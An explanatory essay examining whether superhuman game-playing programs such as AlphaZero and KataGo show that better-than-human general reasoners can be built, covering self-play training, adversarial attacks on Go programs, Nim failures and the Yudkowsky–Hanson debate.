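# Does superhuman performance at narrow tasks show that better-than-human general reasoning systems can be built?

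## The inference and the terms it depends on

Computer programs play chess, Go and several other board games better than any human. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997. Twenty years later AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, passed the human level in chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) after starting from random moves and the rules alone. Some writers on artificial intelligence infer from such results that people can also build systems that reason better than humans on problems nobody prepared them for. Eliezer Yudkowsky made this inference in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He saw no strong reason why an imagined "AGI Zero" (for artificial general intelligence) could not overtake humans at reasoning as AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, had overtaken human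 players at Go.

*Narrow superhuman performance* means outperforming the best humans at one bounded task or family of tasks, such as Go. *General reasoning* means solving many kinds of problems, including kinds the system hasn't met before, by learning and inference on the spot. It takes several steps to infer from narrow superhuman performance that better-than-human general reasoning systems can be built.

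### Five premises

1. Machines outperform the best humans at some tasks.
2. They do so by methods that contain little knowledge of the task.
3. General reasoning is open to such methods, and humans are not near its limit.
4. So some possible architecture (the design of a system before training) reasons better than humans on unfamiliar tasks. This is the *existence claim*.
5. An affordable search would find one. This is the *reachability claim*.

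Premise 1 does not entail premise 4 or premise 5. It is logically possible for thousands of unbeatable specialist programs to exist without any general reasoner. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) gives the example of a system, which one can easily imagine, that solves every item in Raven's Progressive Matrices, the grid puzzles common in IQ tests, and fails at everything else.

Inferring general ability from skill at one task feels natural because it works for people. Chollet (2019) explains why in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. No one is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn, and that ability would have served for many other skills too. A program may have acquired its skill differently. Its designers can write in the knowledge or supply practically unlimited practice. Chollet says this lets them "buy" skill, whatever the system's capacity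 to learn new skills.

The argument therefore has to rely on degrees of support. An observation supports a claim to the extent that one would expect it more if the claim were true than if it were false. Pocket calculators would exist whether or not machines can reason in general, so they give premise 3 almost no support. The argument includes premise 2 because a success that owed little to built-in knowledge of the task may at least be evidence of what the same method could do on other tasks.

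Confidence in the whole chain is a product. Write P(3 | 1, 2) for the probability of premise 3 given premises 1 and 2, and so on; then

P(1 to 5) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1, 2, 3) × P(5 | 1, 2, 3, 4).

Someone who grants premises 1 and 2 and gives each of the three later steps a probability of 80 per cent ends up with 0.8³, or about 51 per cent. That is only a lower bound on the probability of the conclusion, since a better-than-human reasoner might be possible for reasons unrelated to board games. A weak step therefore undermines the argument without showing that the conclusion is false.

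Premise 4 follows almost directly from premise 3, except that the methods might make progress on general reasoning and then stall below the human level. Premise 3 contains two claims, and a critic can accept one and reject the other. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that human intelligence is not general in any meaningful sense and that generality is intractable for machines too, which counts against the first claim. They also argue that human ability is narrow and in places easy to exceed, which supports the second.

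A 128-bit encryption key shows how much the last two premises can differ. The right key exists among about 3.4 × 10³⁸ candidates, but a machine that tried a billion billion keys every second would need about ten trillion years to go through them all. A method that exploited a flaw in the cipher might find the key in an afternoon, but we can't tell from the number of keys whether there is a flaw. Solomonoff induction, an ideal rule for predicting sequences, is a similar example from reasoning. MIRI describes it as extremely general and "utterly intractable".

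A failed search is evidence against reachability by that kind of search, but very little evidence against existence. A working system would establish both claims. Reachability also depends on the budget and the date, because the amount of computing people can afford changes with its price.

### Networks, training and architectures

Most of the systems in this debate are neural networks or contain one. A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an X-ray, passes them through layers of simple units, and outputs an answer, such as the probability of pneumonia. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds the products, and applies a fixed operation to the sum, for instance turning negative values into zero.

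Training means changing the weights so that the answers improve. The simplest case has one weight, w, and the rule output = w × input. Let w be 2, the input 2 and the right answer 6. The output is then 4, and the squared error is (4 − 6)² = 4. The slope of the error with respect to w is 2 × (4 − 6) × 2 = −8, so a slightly larger w would lower the error. The procedure subtracts a small multiple of the slope from w. If the multiple is a tenth, w becomes 2 − 0.1 × (−8) = 2.8, the output becomes 5.6 and the squared error falls to 0.16. Engineers call this gradient descent, and they run it on networks with millions or billions of weights, over very many examples.

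The *training distribution* is the range of cases, with their frequencies, from which the training examples came. If a network has trained on X-rays from one hospital, where one in twenty shows pneumonia, its training distribution reflects that hospital's patients and scanners. A case is *out of distribution* when it differs from the training cases in a way that matters for the answer. An X-ray taken tomorrow at the same hospital is a new case but not out of distribution. An X-ray from another make of scanner may well be out of distribution if the network's answers depend on a texture that only the old scanner produced.

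People often use one name for three different things. The *architecture* is the design before training, which specifies the components, their connections and the computation they can carry out. The *learning algorithm* is the procedure that changes the weights in response to data or reward. The *trained system* is the result of running that algorithm on that architecture with particular data.

AlphaZero illustrates the difference between a general learning algorithm and a general trained system. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) used the same network architecture and learning algorithm for chess, shogi and Go, with almost identical settings. They trained a separate instance for each game through self-play, in which the program generates its training data by playing against itself. Each game therefore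 produced its own data and weights. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), the network trained on shogi cannot play Go well.

So "AlphaZero plays three games at a superhuman level" is true only of the design and learning procedure, since no single trained network plays all three at that level. The premises are ambiguous in the same way. Premise 1 is about trained systems, while premise 2 is about the methods used to produce them. Premise 4 is about an architecture, but an untrained design does not reason at all, so the premise rests on an unstated assumption that some learning algorithm and body of data would bring the design up to standard.

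### What "superhuman" has to specify

*Evaluating AI Evaluation* calls "super-human performance" a vague term and lists what it could mean: better than the average person, the average expert, any human, or humanity's collective ability. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper that sorts AI systems into levels, reserves "superhuman" for systems that outperform all humans. It places Deep Blue one level lower, among systems at or above roughly the 99th percentile of skilled adults, and counts AlphaZero and the chess program Stockfish as superhuman. Narrow superhuman performance, as defined above, matches the paper's top level for narrow systems.

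Even the claim that a system is "better than the best human" is incomplete unless it includes the task, the opponent, the time limit and the resources on each side.

A pocket calculator multiplies ten-digit numbers faster and more reliably than any person. It satisfies premise 1 but fails premise 2, and few people think it shows anything about reasoning. This is probably because humans specified all the rules of the calculation, as Varoquaux suggests in a column for the French newspaper *Les Echos*. Morris and colleagues do not class calculator software as AI.

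A sorting program outperforms a person only in speed. Good methods need roughly n × log₂ n comparisons to sort n items, or about 20 million for a million names. A clerk who made one comparison a second, day and night, would need more than seven months, but could produce the same list.

A chess engine is the clearest case because the rules of the game settle who has won, but the result still depends on the match conditions. Silver and colleagues matched AlphaZero against Stockfish over 100 games at one minute per move, with AlphaZero on a single machine with four of Google's specialised chips and Stockfish on 64 processor threads. AlphaZero gained more from extra thinking time than Stockfish did, so the margin between them depends on the time allowed. Stockfish is also a program, so the claim about humans depends on the separate fact that such engines had long since overtaken human players.

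A program can beat every human at chess without being close to perfect. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest player ever, is good at chess only by human standards. They say that humans in general are bad at the game, and that writing a program that far surpasses Carlsen is no longer particularly difficult. A large margin over humans can therefore reflect human weakness at the task as much as machine strength.

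Superhuman performance is much harder to establish in radiology. A classifier that reads scans better than three out of four radiologists beats the average expert, but it is not superhuman in the strict sense, because the fourth radiologist reads them at least as well. The scoring is a deeper problem. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) points out that researchers often treat human labels as the truth, which assumes that no model trained on those labels can be better than the people who wrote them. If the labels are wrong on 5 of every 100 scans, a perfect classifier would score 95, while a radiologist who made exactly the same mistakes as the labellers would score 100. Only an independent check, such as a biopsy or years of follow-up, could show who was right.

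Tests of language understanding have produced even more doubtful claims of superhuman performance. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examines SuperGLUE, a set of ten English-language tasks. The best systems outscored the human baseline on six of them. On most tasks, the systems answered the full test set but the humans answered a sample of 100 questions, which for one task was 3 per cent of the set. On a reading task where the gap was wide, the human participants earned an average of $3.60 an hour. These scores compare the systems with hurried crowdworkers, who fall well short of the best human readers.

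### What would count as outperforming humans out of distribution

Premise 4 needs an equally careful comparison on tasks outside the training distribution. If a system has practised on ten million examples and its human opponent on none, the difference in their scores mostly reflects the difference in practice, as Chollet's remark about bought skill implies. A fair test would give both sides the same unfamiliar tasks, with the same instructions and number of worked examples and attempts.

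Experimenters can show people and AI systems the same task material, but they cannot equalise prior experience. An adult has spent decades seeing and handling objects, while a large language model (a network trained to predict text) has been trained on more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes. Experimenters can still choose tasks that neither background supplies the answer to, and report the experience each side had beforehand.

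A comparison between people and AI also needs to state how much time each has to learn the task. Goldfeder and colleagues distinguish AI that can do a task out of the box from AI that can learn to do it. The same distinction applies to people. Someone who can't solve a puzzle at first may have mastered it an hour later, so who does better can depend on whether the test allows time to learn. General reasoning, as defined above, includes learning on the spot, so a test that allowed no learning would miss part of it.

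Morris and colleagues leave open whether human participants should have tools, including AI tools, and expect the answer to vary with the task. They prefer to compare a self-driving car with a driver who has modern safety aids, because that is the realistic alternative. Premise 4 compares reasoners, so it seems better there to allow both sides the same tools. If the system may write and run programs during the test, the people should be allowed to as well.

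The comparison also depends on which people the system is measured against. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, requires developers to report the number of human participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they had and how their test differed from the model's. Over a large collection of unfamiliar tasks, no single person is likely to be the best at every one, so beating the best all-round individual is easier than beating the best person at each task. The existence claim requires only that the system beat the best all-round individual, which it could do while losing on some tasks, as very able people do. Morris and colleagues allow for this in their grading, since they expect the share of tasks a general system must pass to be very high but probably below 100 per cent.

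## What superhuman game programs learn, and where they fail

Premise 2 of the inference is that superhuman results come from methods that contain little knowledge of the task. Its best support comes from board games, where "general" can apply at three levels. A *trained player* would be general if it handled every position of its game well, or could play other games too. A *training method* is general if it produces strong players for many games. A *type of network* is general if it can learn whatever pattern a game depends on. The known failures of superhuman game programs are evidence about different levels.

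### From Deep Blue to MuZero

Deep Blue used knowledge that people had built into it to beat Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, by 3½ games to 2½. According to Silver and colleagues, programs like it score a position by adding up features such as king safety and pawn structure, each with a carefully tuned weight. They search a vast tree of continuations using alpha-beta, which skips any line it can prove to be no better than one already examined. Adapting any of this to another game takes a great deal of human work.

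According to *Learning to Play*, nobody managed to write down comparable features for Go, so programs had to learn them. DeepMind's AlphaGo used a policy network to propose moves and a value network to predict the winner. The policy network trained first on the moves of human experts, then improved through self-play. One version of AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. A later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

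AlphaGo Zero learned without human games. In DeepMind's announcement, Silver and Hassabis (2017) explained that for some problems human knowledge is too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how the program started from random play, given only the rules and the stones on the board. After three days of training, it won all 100 games against the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. A larger network, trained for 40 days, won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which had used human data and had beaten leading professionals 60–0 online.

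The same team trained a copy of the network to imitate human experts. The copy predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught AlphaGo Zero did, but was losing to it within a day. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences, then came to prefer variants that professionals had never used. It mastered the "ladder", a capturing sequence that can run across the whole board, only late in training, although human beginners learn it in their first lessons.

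AlphaZero removed most of what was specific to Go in AlphaGo Zero. Rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't change the value of the position, and AlphaGo Zero had used this to get eight training examples from every position. This doesn't work in chess, where pawns move in only one direction, so AlphaZero didn't use it for any game. The table gives the results of the 100-game matches, with scores from the named player's point of view.

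| Player | Self-play games | Training time | Opponent | Wins–draws–losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, small network | 4.9 million | 3 days | AlphaGo (Lee Sedol version) | 100–0–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, large network | 29 million | 40 days | AlphaGo Master | 89–0–11 |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish | 28–72–0 |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo | 90–2–8 |
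| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Zero (3-day version) | 60–0–40 |

The short training times reflect the hardware. AlphaZero generated its games on 5,000 of Google's specialised chips, and a single chip would have needed about five years to generate as many games as they did in nine hours.

MuZero (2020) plans with a model of the game that it learns itself, whereas AlphaZero looks ahead by applying the real rules to imagined moves. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go, and the same method also worked on Atari video games. It still needed real games to learn from, and something outside the program had to enforce the rules and keep score.

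### One turn of AlphaZero's loop

AlphaZero's network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each legal move and a value, v, between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win). Both outputs are meaningless before training. Each pass through the training loop has four steps.

**Search.** The program runs 800 simulations from the current position. Each simulation follows a path through possible continuations, and at every position on the path it picks the move with the highest score. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, who rebuilt the algorithm for their own experiments, write out the standard form of the score:

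Q + c × P × √(total visits to the position) / (1 + N)

Q is the average value that earlier simulations found after the move, P is the network's probability for it, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores.

Suppose there are two legal moves, c is 1 and the search has passed through the position 16 times. Move A has a probability of 0.8, 15 visits and an average value of 0.3, so it scores 0.3 + 0.8 × 4/16 = 0.5. Move B has a probability of 0.2, one visit and an average value of 0.2, so it scores 0.2 + 0.2 × 4/2 = 0.6. The next simulation tries B because the search has hardly examined it, even though A looks better so far. When a simulation reaches a position that isn't yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once, and the program includes the result in the averages of all the moves on the path.

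The program turns each move's share of the search visits into a new set of probabilities, π. It uses these to pick a move, plays it, and searches again for the other side.

When the game ends, the rules determine the result, z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The program stores every position from the game with its π and z.

**Train.** Gradient descent changes the weights, θ, to reduce the loss

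(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + k‖θ‖²

where the sum runs over the moves a, and p(a) is the network's own probability for a move. The first term is large when the predicted value was far from the result: if v was 0.4 in a game the player won, it contributes 0.36. The second is large when the network's probabilities differ from the search's. If the search split its visits 75 to 25 between two moves and the network had said 50 to 50, the term is 0.69, and it would fall to 0.56 if the network matched the search. The last term discourages extreme weights.

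The loop improves play because a search usually finds better moves than the network proposes on its own. Training teaches the network to immediately propose the moves that the search took 800 simulations to find, so the next search starts from better proposals. This only works if the network's early value estimates are at least slightly better than random, because the search relies on them to find better moves.

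### What carries over from one game to another

The same method works for different games, but each game needs its own weights, and in most cases weights from one game can't be copied into the network for another. The chess network takes a position as 119 grids of 8 × 8 numbers and has outputs for 4,672 encoded moves, while the shogi network takes 362 grids of 9 × 9 and has outputs for 11,259. The first and last layers of the chess network therefore don't fit shogi.

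The method also has conditions, and board games meet all of them:

- It needs a simulator. AlphaZero has perfect knowledge of the rules and applies them hundreds of times for every move it makes.
- The score must be clear. The rules say who has won, and nobody has to judge whether a game went well.
- Repetition must be cheap. A person who played ten games of chess a day would need about 12,000 years to play as many as AlphaZero did in training.

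Medicine, for example, meets none of these conditions well. A doctor can't try 800 treatments on copies of the same patient, and the patient's recovery may take years and be hard to grade. MuZero relaxes only the first condition, and only for the search.

Premise 2 is therefore true of AlphaZero, with a qualification. Its developers told it nothing about how to play well, but they gave it the complete rules for legal moves and for winning. They also chose an encoding that suits a board of squares. This is much less knowledge than Deep Blue was given, but for many tasks outside games nobody could supply the equivalent.

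### A weak player that beats KataGo

A program that has beaten every human opponent might still play badly in positions that strong opponents rarely produce. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for such positions in games against KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone could download. KataGo trains by self-play, much as AlphaZero does.

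The researchers froze a copy of KataGo and trained a second program, the adversary, on games against it. The adversary learned only from its own moves, so it wasn't trained to imitate KataGo. In its tree search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query that network on any position but had no access to the weights. The adversary's own weights were random at the start, and it played progressively stronger opponents, first early versions of KataGo and then the latest version with increasing amounts of search.

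The first adversary exploited a technicality in the scoring rules that KataGo used, under which a few stray enemy stones can cancel a player's territory unless the player removes them. KataGo, playing without search, passed before removing them, the adversary passed too, and the game ended with the adversary ahead. The adversary won 99.9 per cent of games this way. When Wang and colleagues then prevented KataGo from passing early, this adversary lost all 1,000 games.

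They trained another adversary against the patched program, and it found a more serious weakness. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group, then surrounds and captures it. For most of such a game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent. That estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture, when nothing can save the group.

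This *cyclic* attack won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo when KataGo played without search. When KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which Wang and colleagues judge to be well beyond the best humans, the attack won 95.7 per cent of games. It still won 72 per cent of 50 games when the unpatched KataGo examined ten million positions before each move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware. Training the adversary took about 14 per cent as much computing as training KataGo.

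Amateurs beat the adversary, a program that plays Go poorly, yet it beats a program that beats professionals. Self-play training ought to be safest in a game where whoever beats a strong player is even stronger, and Go had looked like such a game at high levels.

People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games, then played its strategy without computer help. He won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Other players have since beaten the Go programs ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai in similar ways.

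KataGo is still superhuman against people who play ordinary Go, but a good player who knows about the rings can beat it. The failure is first of all in KataGo's trained weights, which produce wrong evaluations of particular positions. But several teams trained Go programs separately and got the same weakness, which suggests that it comes from something the programs share.

### Attempts to repair the players

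KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of the program's self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new KataGo that examined only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new networks, and it won 47 per cent of games against a KataGo that examined 4,096 positions per move, using a different version of the cyclic attack.

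Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, each aimed at a different possible cause.

The first defence was more training of the same kind. By then KataGo had trained on cyclic positions for much longer, and Wu had added examples from newer attacks. A new adversary still won 56 per cent of games against the May 2024 network, with the network searching 65,536 positions per move. Another beat the December 2023 network in 91 per cent of games, at 512 positions per move, with a trick that involved no ring. KataGo gave away two stones for nothing and then could not capture one in return, because the rules forbid a move that repeats an earlier position. It made this mistake even though its input marks the moves this rule makes illegal.

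For the second defence, the team trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained a new adversary against the improved KataGo, and did this nine times. The final KataGo beat nearly all the attacks it had trained against. The last adversary, trained with about a quarter as much computation as the final KataGo, still won 42 per cent of games when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. A separate adversary, which was not used in KataGo's training and took less than 5 per cent as much computation to train, won 81 per cent at 512 positions per move. It won only 4 per cent at 4,096, so the defence did make some attacks much harder.

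The third defence changed the type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the board and combines the local patterns they detect into larger ones. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local test for whether a group is safe, which would fail on a big ring. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program around a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program won two of three games against professionals, but an adversary adapted to it used the ring attack to win 78 per cent of their games.

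That last experiment does the most to narrow down the cause of the failure. It rules out convolution, although a deeper transformer or some other design might still do better. Tseng and colleagues think the cause is either AlphaZero-style self-play or deep learning in general. They lean towards self-play, because a program that plays only against itself may settle on a way of judging groups that neither side has reason to test. Training against a varied population of opponents might avoid this, but they did not try it.

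The defences also show how narrowly these programs learn. A fixed attack is easy to defend against, but a network that has learned to stop one version of the ring can be helpless against the next, even when a human would see only a slight difference and find both equally easy to stop. KataGo did not learn the general idea of a ring from a large number of examples, although amateurs pick it up from a short explanation.

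### Nim, where the loop fails to start

The Go programs fail in rare positions and play excellently everywhere else. In the game of Nim, AlphaZero's method can fail to produce a good player at all. Two players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Charles Bouton published a complete solution in 1901, and anyone who can write numbers in binary can apply it.

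In binary, heaps of 3, 4 and 5 are written 011, 100 and 101, with columns for fours, twos and ones. The *nim-sum* records whether each column contains an odd or an even number of 1s.

| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of 1s | even | odd | even |

If every column is even, the player to move loses against correct play. If any column is odd, the player to move can win by making them all even. Here the twos column is odd, and only the heap of 3 has a 1 in that column. The only winning move is to take two counters from that heap, which leaves 1, 4 and 5. The opponent's next move changes exactly one heap, so it makes at least one column odd again. If the opponent removes the heap of 5, for instance, the first player takes three from the heap of 4. That leaves 1 and 1, so the opponent has to take one and leave the last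 for the first player.

Zhou and Riis trained AlphaZero-style players on Nim boards of five, six and seven heaps. The five-heap board had heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters, and the larger boards added heaps of 11 and then 13. They judged whether each player was a *champion*, which wins from the normal starting position, if necessary by steering the game into positions it knows, or an *expert*, which finds the best move in every position that can legally arise. Match results measure whether a player is a champion. In Nim one can also measure expertise exactly, because the nim-sum gives the right answer for every position.

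| Heaps | Possible positions | Simulations per move | Accuracy of the value network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 50 | about 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | 60 | just over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | 100 | about 50% |

Even the figure of 90 per cent overstates the network's skill. Of the 3,840 positions on the five-heap board, 384 are lost for the player to move, so a program that called every position a win would also be right 90 per cent of the time. On the larger boards, that program would be right even more often, and its accuracy would easily exceed that of both networks.

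The policy network's choice of moves also got worse as heaps were added, from far better than chance with five heaps to almost indistinguishable from random choice with seven. From the starting position with seven heaps, it gave nearly equal probabilities to all the moves. One winning move from that position is to take seven counters from the heap of 11, but after more than four million simulations that move had received 1.15 per cent of the visits.

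The five-heap player was a champion but not an expert. In the starting position, it gave a probability of 97.9 per cent to the winning move, removing the heap of 9. If two counters are first taken from the heap of 7, the heaps are 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, and the winning move is to take seven from the heap of 9. The player instead gave 97.4 per cent to taking eight, which loses. Four million simulations did not correct the mistake, because the search hardly ever tried the winning move.

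The cause is *parity*, whether a number is odd or even. If every heap on the board has a single counter, the player to move wins when the number of heaps is odd. If you can't see whether one corner of the board holds another counter, you can't tell from the rest who is winning. In chess and Go, you can judge much better from part of the board. A player who is a queen ahead on the visible part of a chessboard is probably winning, whatever the hidden part contains.

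AlphaZero's training depends on partial clues about which side is ahead. In the first self-play games, both sides move almost at random. In chess, the side that happens to win material still wins more often, so the results contain a faint signal, which the value network learns and the search strengthens. In Nim, a random later move can turn a won position into a lost one, so the final result is weak evidence of who stood better ten moves earlier. A rough rule can't help the network either, since a rule that is right about all the columns but one is no better than a guess about the one that matters. The network's values therefore stay close to noise, so the search doesn't favor good moves and the next round of training has no better play to learn from.

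Zhou and Riis ran two control experiments to find out which part was at fault. In the first, they replaced the network with a table that stores a separate entry for every position. With otherwise identical training on five heaps, the table's choice of moves was around 80 per cent accurate, about twice as accurate as the network's. In the second, they kept the network but changed the game so that each player owned certain heaps and could take counters only from those. Parity no longer matters then, because the best plan is to take one counter at a time. The network learned it within ten rounds of training.

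Both results point to the type of network as the cause. The first is weaker evidence than it looks, because the table was no better than the network at judging who was winning. A table also has no information about positions it has never visited, so it would be useless on a large board. The second is stronger evidence, because the same loop and the same input succeeded once parity was removed.

The failure also has more to do with learning than with what the network can represent. Engineers have long been able to set a network's weights by hand so that it computes parity perfectly, but gradient descent on self-play data does not find such weights. Zhou and Riis used a recurrent network, which reads the heaps in sequence even though their order doesn't matter, and they concede that a design with the right symmetry might learn better. They did not try to prove that no AlphaZero-style program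 could master Nim. Their study is evidence of a weakness in standard networks trained by self-play. A programmer who knows Bouton's rule can write a perfect Nim player in a few lines of code.

### Composed chess positions

Champion-level chess programs have similar gaps. The original AlphaZero is not public, so Zhou and Riis examined Leela Chess Zero, an open program built on the same principles. They gave it a chess position that imitates a small game of Nim, in which each side tries to leave the other without a harmless pawn move. The policy network assigned a probability of 50.4 per cent to a losing pawn move. The value network evaluated the right move correctly, and the search found that move after examining only a few positions.

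Search does not always correct the network's mistakes. In a position from a real game against Stockfish, White could force checkmate in five moves, but Leela had not found the mate after examining more than a million positions. Alpha-beta search would typically find it almost at once, because it does not rely on a network to prioritize moves. This failure shows a weakness in one part of Leela's method, the search's dependence on learned move proposals, where the older method still had an advantage.

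The mathematician Roger Penrose took an interest in chess positions that are easier for people to assess than for engines. In his best-known example, Black is far ahead in pieces, including three bishops, all on dark squares. Black's other strong pieces are stuck behind a wall of pawns, and White can draw by keeping the king on light squares. A person sees this by noticing that nothing can change. Engines of the time added up the pieces and rated Black as winning.

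In *Diversifying AI* (2023), Tom Zahavy and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared AlphaZero with a modified version on Penrose positions and other hard puzzles. The modified version contained a league of players that were rewarded in training for playing differently from one another. The league solved twice as many of the hard puzzles as AlphaZero, including Penrose positions. Since the basic method did better with more varied players, AlphaZero's failures there seem to reflect mainly the limits of a single player trained on a narrow range of games. This fits Tseng and colleagues' suspicion about self-play against one's equal.

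### Do humans have the same kind of blind spot?

A defender of these programs can answer that people have similar blind spots and still count as reasoners. Professionals studied corner play in Go for centuries without finding variants that AlphaGo Zero discovered in days. A strong chess player can fall for an opening trap, and few Nim players would work out the winning strategy without reading about it.

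The comparison between KataGo and human players is also unequal. The cyclic adversary trained for the equivalent of more than 2,000 days on a single graphics processor, against an opponent that could not change, and it could run KataGo's network on any position. No one has searched a top human player for weaknesses in this way, and a copy of a human champion that could not learn might well have some absurd ones too.

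This reply answers the claim that a blind spot shows a program doesn't understand its game, but it does less to explain the difference in how people and programs recover. A professional who lost a large ring of stones would ask what had happened, and would probably watch for rings of every shape from the next game on. KataGo's weights stay fixed while it plays, so it can keep losing the same way. Even when its developer retrained it on the attack, it learned the examples much better than the idea behind them. The difference is larger in Nim. Most people never discover the rule by playing, but once they have learned it with three heaps they can apply it to fifty, while AlphaZero's method was already failing at seven.

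## Whether success at games is evidence about general reasoning

The dispute is over whether AlphaGo Zero's success makes it more likely that methods with little built-in knowledge can achieve general reasoning (premise 3). Nobody in this debate claims that the program itself can reason generally. In October 2017, soon after DeepMind published the program's results, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, agreed on the facts but disagreed about how much those facts proved.

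### The "AGI Zero" argument

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky began debating in 2008 whether a single AI system could improve so suddenly that it overtook the rest of the world, a scenario they called "foom". Hanson thought a system's architecture would matter much less than the specialised components supplied by an economy full of AI companies and the accumulated knowledge of particular fields. Yudkowsky thought architecture could matter enormously, and gave the difference between humans and chimpanzees as an example. Hanson saw that difference as a one-time gain from being able to accumulate culture.

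In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. Go players had built up openings and tactics over centuries and taught them to children from an early age. AlphaGo Zero used none of this knowledge and played better than the version that had. Yudkowsky understood Hanson to hold that such bodies of knowledge should stop AI from making rapid gains in many fields at once. Yudkowsky also stressed that Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to playing far beyond human ability in about two years, without any program having to redesign itself.

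He conceded that AlphaGo "clearly isn't a general AI" and that people are much more general because they do something it doesn't. But he argued that if even systems with that ability could progress only slowly, one field at a time, and with parts from a large market, then systems without it should not have progressed as AlphaGo Zero did.

Yudkowsky extended the argument to reasoning in December, in a reply to Chollet that MIRI published. Chollet had argued that human intelligence depends on culture and upbringing. Yudkowsky answered that skill at Go does too, since even a very talented person who had to reinvent the game alone could not expect to beat a professional of the lowest rank. AlphaGo Zero learned to play without this inherited knowledge. Yudkowsky saw no reason to suppose that general problem-solving differs so sharply from Go that no system could teach itself in the same way. Human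 civilisation also taught itself, he wrote, since "we didn't learn from aliens".

Yudkowsky placed learners on a scale by how much they can learn. A simple rule that estimates a coin's bias from earlier tosses can learn very little, AlphaGo Zero can learn more, a human can learn more still, and Solomonoff induction can learn more than any human. His "AGI Zero" would understand how to reason, do science and learn from documents better than humans do. He allowed that someone might have a good counterargument, though he had not seen one.

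The argument works best against universal rules. A single counterexample refutes the rule that no single system can get much further with a problem than human civilisation has, and Yudkowsky points out that Deep Blue already was one. But refuting the rule doesn't show that reasoning is another exception. Yudkowsky's case for that relies on there being no break in the scale between Go and general problems, and ordering learners from narrow to broad doesn't tell us how hard it is to build a broader one.

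The comparison with civilisation is also loose. People had no simulator to practise on and had to learn which ideas worked from harvests, bridges and experiments, many of which took years. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay added that people get most of what they know from other people. Someone who has never been to China can't work out facts about it from private experience, whereas a Go player can see all the information they need on the board.

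The contrast between three days and several centuries also looks different when measured in games instead of time. Another commenter estimated that a keen player who plays two games a day for 60 years plays about 44,000 games, and that humanity has played about five trillion. AlphaGo Zero passed the best humans after 4.9 million games, which is about a million times fewer than humanity has played but over a hundred times more than one person plays in a lifetime. Go players objected that counting games misses most of how people learn, since they also solve set problems and discuss positions with each other. Still, general reasoning includes learning on the spot, so the comparison with one person seems more relevant. By that comparison, AlphaGo Zero seems to have learned slowly from each game and made up for it by playing very quickly.

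### Hanson's reply

Hanson answered that computing has long had simple, general tools that outperform people at specific tasks. Computers sort lists better than anyone can. Linear regression, which predicts one quantity from a weighted sum of others, makes better predictions than people, and it is built from a more general tool, matrix inversion. Hanson regarded AlphaGo Zero as a valuable new tool of this kind. But such tools had not brought anyone close to a system with human-level ability across the whole economy, and he doubted that AlphaGo Zero was the last one needed, or even nearly the last.

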